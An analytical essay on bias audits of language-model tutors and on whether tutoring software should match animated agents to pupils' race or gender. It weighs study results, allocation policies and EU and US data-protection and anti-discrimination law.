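*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) audited whole tutoring conversations. Five language-model tutors helped a simulated student, played by a small version of Llama, with questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The tutor's prompt included one fact about the student, such as gender, immigration background, first language or family income. The student's own prompt stayed the same, so any consistent difference came from the fact given to the tutor.

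Another language model then judged whether the tutor noticed mistakes, gave away answers, broke the problem into steps, left the student something to do, and corrected errors gently. For each pair of groups, the researchers ranked the questions by the size of the difference in scores and calculated:

r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

W₊ is the sum of the ranks for questions on which the first group scored higher, and W₋ is the sum for the others. For example, differences of +3, +1 and −2 have ranks of 3, 1 and 2, so r is (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33. If the tutor treats the groups alike, r should be close to zero.

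The largest gaps were for first language and immigration background. In physics, the average size of r for first language was 0.28 with a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 with GPT-5-mini. Gender gaps were generally smaller. Models that tutored better were not fairer, and the weakest model was the most consistent.

The researchers treat an r of 0.10 or more as meaningful, but a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. GPT-5-mini tutored on only 150 physics questions, and with that many pairs, the average size of r would be about 0.08 even if the tutor treated both groups identically. The largest language gaps are well above this level, while many of the gender gaps are not. The averages also ignore the sign of r, so they do not show whether girls or boys got the better tutoring.

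In a separate test, the researchers independently varied the gender given in the simulated student's prompt and the student's gender given in the tutor's prompt. They did not vary the tutor's own gender, so this is not a test of matching. In 11 of 15 comparisons, the gender gap was larger when the two prompts conflicted. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues conclude that contradictory information amplifies bias.

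There is a simpler explanation, which these invented quality scores illustrate:

| Simulated student | Tutor's prompt says male | Tutor's prompt says female |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 50 | 47 |
| Female | 55 | 52 |

Here the female student's replies raise the score by 5 points, and telling the tutor that the student is female lowers it by 3. When the prompts agree, the gap between the female and male students is 52 − 50 = 2. When they disagree, it is 55 − 47 = 8. The contradiction has no effect of its own. The gap is larger because the two effects add together instead of partly cancelling out. The tutor's bias is the 3-point fall within each row.

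The simulated student followed instructions to be unmotivated, make mistakes and ask for the answer. Unlike a child, it could not feel patronised or stop using the tutor. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues acknowledge that real learners make different errors and persist and seek help differently. The audit can therefore show that a tutor behaves unequally, but not how much less a child would learn as a result. They had an ethical reason for using a simulation, since deliberately exposing children to possibly biased teaching could harm them.

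### Names and voices

A model can pick up clues about race and gender from a student's name, so never recording them may not prevent these problems. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues replaced the explicit description with one of four names: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. Some gaps remained, especially in physics. But they used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so a model might have been reacting to that name rather than to the group.

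Other studies found weaker effects for names. Tan and colleagues found that names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the name on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applicants rather than rate them changed the results about as much as the names did. An audit of a tutor should therefore use many names and more than one scoring method.

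A student's voice gives a tutoring system more clues about who the student is. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested three models that process speech without first turning it into text. The researchers used voice cloning to ask the same questions in six English accents, each with a male and a female voice, and collected 2,880 answers. The questions were requests for general advice rather than tutoring.

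Accent made no significant difference to how helpful an AI judge found the answers overall. But 18 people who compared answers without knowing the accent found those given to Eastern European and Chinese voices less helpful than those given to American ones. Their choices imply that people would prefer the answer given to an American voice over one given to an Eastern European voice about 64 per cent of the time. The answers were equally polite, so a student could get worse help and not be able to tell from the tone.

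Each combination of accent and gender had only one voice, so the cause might be something else about the speaker. Almost all the unhelpful answers also came from the two weaker models. The strongest, Qwen3-Omni, gave only four of the 879 lowest-rated answers. It identified the speaker's gender correctly 98 per cent of the time, but the accent only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. A voice tutor could therefore match agents to students by gender without asking, but would often be wrong if it tried to match by accent.

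### Keeping the face separate from the teaching

None of these audits tested an agent matched to the student's race or gender, but they suggest a precaution for anyone who builds one. The software that draws the agent's face can use this information without passing it to the language model that writes the lesson. The model would still receive names and writing style, but not an explicit description of the student, which affected essay feedback more consistently.

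The agent's own identity should also stay out of the prompt. A developer might tell the model to speak as a Black woman to match the agent's appearance. Weissburg and colleagues cite research in which models given such identities applied stereotypes to themselves and reasoned less well when assigned certain identities. A company that uses such prompts could give Black students a tutor that looks like them but explains mathematics worse.

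Leaving out a student's identity does not make the teaching neutral. Without a description of the student, the models in the Stanford study still concentrated on errors, which Tan told FutureEd was rather discouraging. She and her colleagues argue that responding to identity may be better than ignoring it, provided the company is open about how its system does this. That seems right when a student asks for examples from her own culture, but their argument is a poor reason to let a model guess what a Hispanic student needs.

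Teachers can often give the model more useful information than a student's race or gender, which don't show what the student needs to work on. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, told Sparks that she describes the skill she wants a student to develop, such as writing answers of four or five sentences instead of one to three.

The same principle applies to tools for teachers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a test of a Khan Academy assistant that drafts plans for children in special education. When the researchers changed only the child's race, the proposed support differed. They generated only 27 plans for each group, so a difference of less than about 27 percentage points in how often two groups received a common proposal could plausibly be due to chance. But these plans are legally binding in the United States, so even a small real difference could affect the help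 a child gets.

### Four policies in a class of 40

Suppose a class has three ethnic groups of 24, 10 and 6 pupils, and a company has drawn one agent to match each group. The company could give everyone the same default agent, match pupils automatically, let them choose, or rotate the agents so every pupil spends equal time with each. The table shows how much lesson time pupils would spend with a matching agent.

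| Policy | Group of 24 | Group of 10 | Group of 6 | Whole class | Sensitive records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default from the largest group | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| Automatic matching without errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| Free choice, if pupils choose at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Equal rotation | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The default produces more matches than rotation across the whole class, but only because the largest group gets all of them. A compromise would be to share the time in proportion to the groups' sizes, so that pupils in the three groups would have a matching agent 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the time, or 44.5 per cent overall (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). The smallest group would get fewer matches than under equal rotation, but more than under the default.

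The figure for free choice is harder to predict. It would probably be above 33 per cent and could differ between groups, because most schoolchildren pick an agent of their own gender but choices by race are less consistent. The company would not need to ask anyone's race, although someone might be able to guess it from a record of the choices. The menu should start with no agent selected, because many pupils would keep whichever one appeared first.

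A matching agent is a benefit only if matching has an effect. If a matching agent raised every pupil's score by 0.1 standard deviations, automatic matching would raise the class average by 0.1, the default by 0.06 and rotation by 0.03. The default would also create a gap of 0.1 between the largest group and everyone else. If the effect were zero, all four policies would produce the same learning, and the company would have collected 40 sensitive records for no benefit. Experiments have rarely detected an effect of matching on learning, so the company cannot assume that matching would help.

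The effect could also differ between groups. Research on human teachers suggests that Black students in the United States may gain most from matching. If only the six pupils in the smallest group benefited, they would gain nothing under the default, a third of the possible benefit under rotation and all of it under automatic matching, so refusing to match would do the most harm in this case.

Automatic matching would also make mistakes, and they would fall unevenly. Suppose software guesses each pupil's group from a name and is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors divided equally between the other two groups. On average, it would misplace four of the 40 pupils. The smallest group's agent would go to about 5.4 pupils from that group (0.9 × 6) and 1.7 from the others (0.05 × 34), so nearly a quarter of the pupils who got it would not belong to the group. For the largest group's agent,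 the share would be under 4 per cent.

Asking pupils would reduce these errors, but some pupils would not fit any of the categories. A child with one Black and one white parent might feel equally at home with either agent, or with neither. The company would also need a rule for pupils who preferred not to answer, and giving them an agent from the largest group by default would bring back the original problem.

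With rotation, pupils may dislike losing a tutor they have grown used to, and a new character every lesson could distract them. Changing the agent at the start of each topic would be less disruptive. The company would also have to rotate the agents' roles, because a schedule in which a white male agent always taught physics and a Black female agent always gave encouragement would reinforce a stereotype.

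### The case for matching

The best argument for automatic matching is that it gives all pupils what the default already gives the majority, a tutor who looks like them. In the imaginary class, 24 pupils have such a tutor in every lesson without asking. The other 16 have one only if they open a menu and request it, perhaps with classmates watching.

Students may want to see people like themselves in a position of knowledge because it shows them that they belong there, an argument that does not rely on test scores. Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI's Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024) describes research in which Faye-Marie Vassel and her colleagues asked language models for stories about a successful student and a struggling one. The struggling student usually had a name associated with a minority, by a factor of a thousand in some settings. Native Americans rarely appeared as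 learners. Vassel argues that such portrayals, or the absence of any, can harm students' sense of belonging.

She measured the stories, not how students felt after reading them. But a school can reasonably decide that an all-white cast of teachers is unfair without waiting for proof of psychological harm. Most people would think the same about a textbook in which every scientist was a white man.

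The need for representation is a strong argument against a single default agent but a much weaker one for automatic matching. A school can recruit Black teachers without assigning each Black child to one. Similarly, a program can have a varied cast that every pupil meets, either by rotating the agents or by letting pupils choose, and neither requires it to decide what race a child is. Anyone defending matching would therefore have to argue that part-time representation is not enough, and there is little evidence for that.

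### The case against sorting pupils

An institution that assigns tutors by race teaches children that who teaches them should depend on race. This is an objection to the practice even if all the tutors are equally good. Pupils would notice the pattern as soon as they looked at each other's screens, and many might conclude that people learn best from others of their own race.

Automatic matching would also disadvantage the majority. The 24 pupils in the largest group would never have a tutor from another group, so a policy designed to help minorities could leave these pupils' stereotypes unchanged.

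Matching also forces people into categories that may not fit. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues acknowledge that the categories in their audit leave out students of mixed heritage and nonbinary students. Such gaps make an audit's results less complete, but in a tutoring system they mean that a child sees a wrongly matched face every day.

The agent's face can also reveal private information. If the class knows that the program matches agents to pupils, anyone who sees the screen can tell how the system has classified the person using it. This could expose a transgender pupil whose classmates know them by a different gender from the one on their school record. Encrypting the database would not help, because the agent's appearance reveals the recorded gender.

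A defender of automatic matching could fairly reply that these harms are speculative too, and that adults already sort pupils in less visible ways. Letting pupils choose their agent from a menu is still preferable unless someone shows that automatic matching has a benefit that choice does not. Pupils who want a matching agent can pick one from the menu, and no one is sorted in a way they object to and cannot easily undo.

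### European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a person's racial or ethnic origin as special-category data, which it protects most strictly. A company may not use this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, European data-protection authorities consider that inferences about sensitive characteristics can also be special-category data.

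Gender is personal data under the GDPR, so a company needs a lawful reason to use it, even though it is not on the regulation's list of specially protected data. When an online service relies on consent to use a child's data, a parent must give that consent if the child is under 16, though countries may lower this limit to as low as 13. Consent must also be freely given, which would be hard to show if pupils who refused lost access to the tutor.

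The EU's AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, including those that infer a pupil's race from their voice. The ban does not cover inferring sex. Written names are not biometric data, so guessing race or sex from them is mainly a matter for the GDPR.

The ban may have a gap. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that sorting people by a physical trait such as skin colour is not in itself prohibited. A company might therefore use a webcam to copy a pupil's skin tone onto an agent and claim that it never inferred race. The result would be nearly the same as if it had, and it is unclear how a regulator would respond.

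The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* sets out. A tutor could not infer from a webcam that a pupil was anxious and switch to a more reassuring face. Both bans have applied since February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that regulators had announced no enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions.

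The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the existing bans as they were. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation delayed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These systems include AI that evaluates what pupils have learned in order to steer their learning, so many tutoring systems will have to comply.

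The amendment also made it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider may do this only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. A company could use this exception to check whether its tutor gives Black pupils less criticism, but could not keep the same records to choose those pupils' agents.

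EU discrimination law treats race and gender differently in education. The 2000 directive on racial equality covers education and forbids treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. The 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services excludes education, so the rules on matching agents to pupils by gender depend largely on national law.

### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's special categories. The main federal privacy law for younger children, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A 2025 amendment added voiceprints and facial templates to the information covered. A separate law restricts what schools may disclose from pupils' records, but lets them share data with contractors who do the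 school's work under its control. A tutoring company could therefore break the law by how it uses data on race and gender, even if it obtained the data lawfully from a school.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Title 34—Education*, a school may not provide a service "in a different manner" because of race, or subject anyone to "separate treatment". The rule covers contractual arrangements, so a school cannot avoid it by buying the software. That wording was still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discrimination prohibited*.

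Giving each race its own tutor closely fits the ordinary meaning of separate treatment. A company could argue that automatic matching still treats everyone equally, since each pupil gets a tutor of the same quality. This argument has some force because the department generally asks whether a school treated a student less favourably than others in a similar position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Race Discrimination at School*. The rule reaches well beyond grades and admissions, since awarding a title such as Homecoming King by race would also break the law, according to the same document.

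Public schools must also obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A school that classifies individual pupils by race has to show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2007, the Supreme Court struck down two districts' plans that used pupils' race to decide which schools they attended, even though the plans were meant to integrate the schools. A district that assigned tutors by race would have to defend separating pupils with little evidence that it helps them learn.

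The rules on sex are somewhat looser. Title IX forbids sex discrimination in education that receives federal money, but it allows single-sex classes under certain conditions. The Constitution requires a public school to have an "exceedingly persuasive justification" for treating girls and boys differently. The trial in which female tutors raised girls' interest in STEM might support an optional programme, but those tutors were human, so the result may not apply to software tutors.

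A default agent, a free choice of agents and a rotation all avoid most of these problems, because the school offers every pupil the same thing and does not classify anyone. They do not guarantee fair teaching, so the school still has to check whether the language model behind the agent treats pupils named Lakisha and Emily alike.
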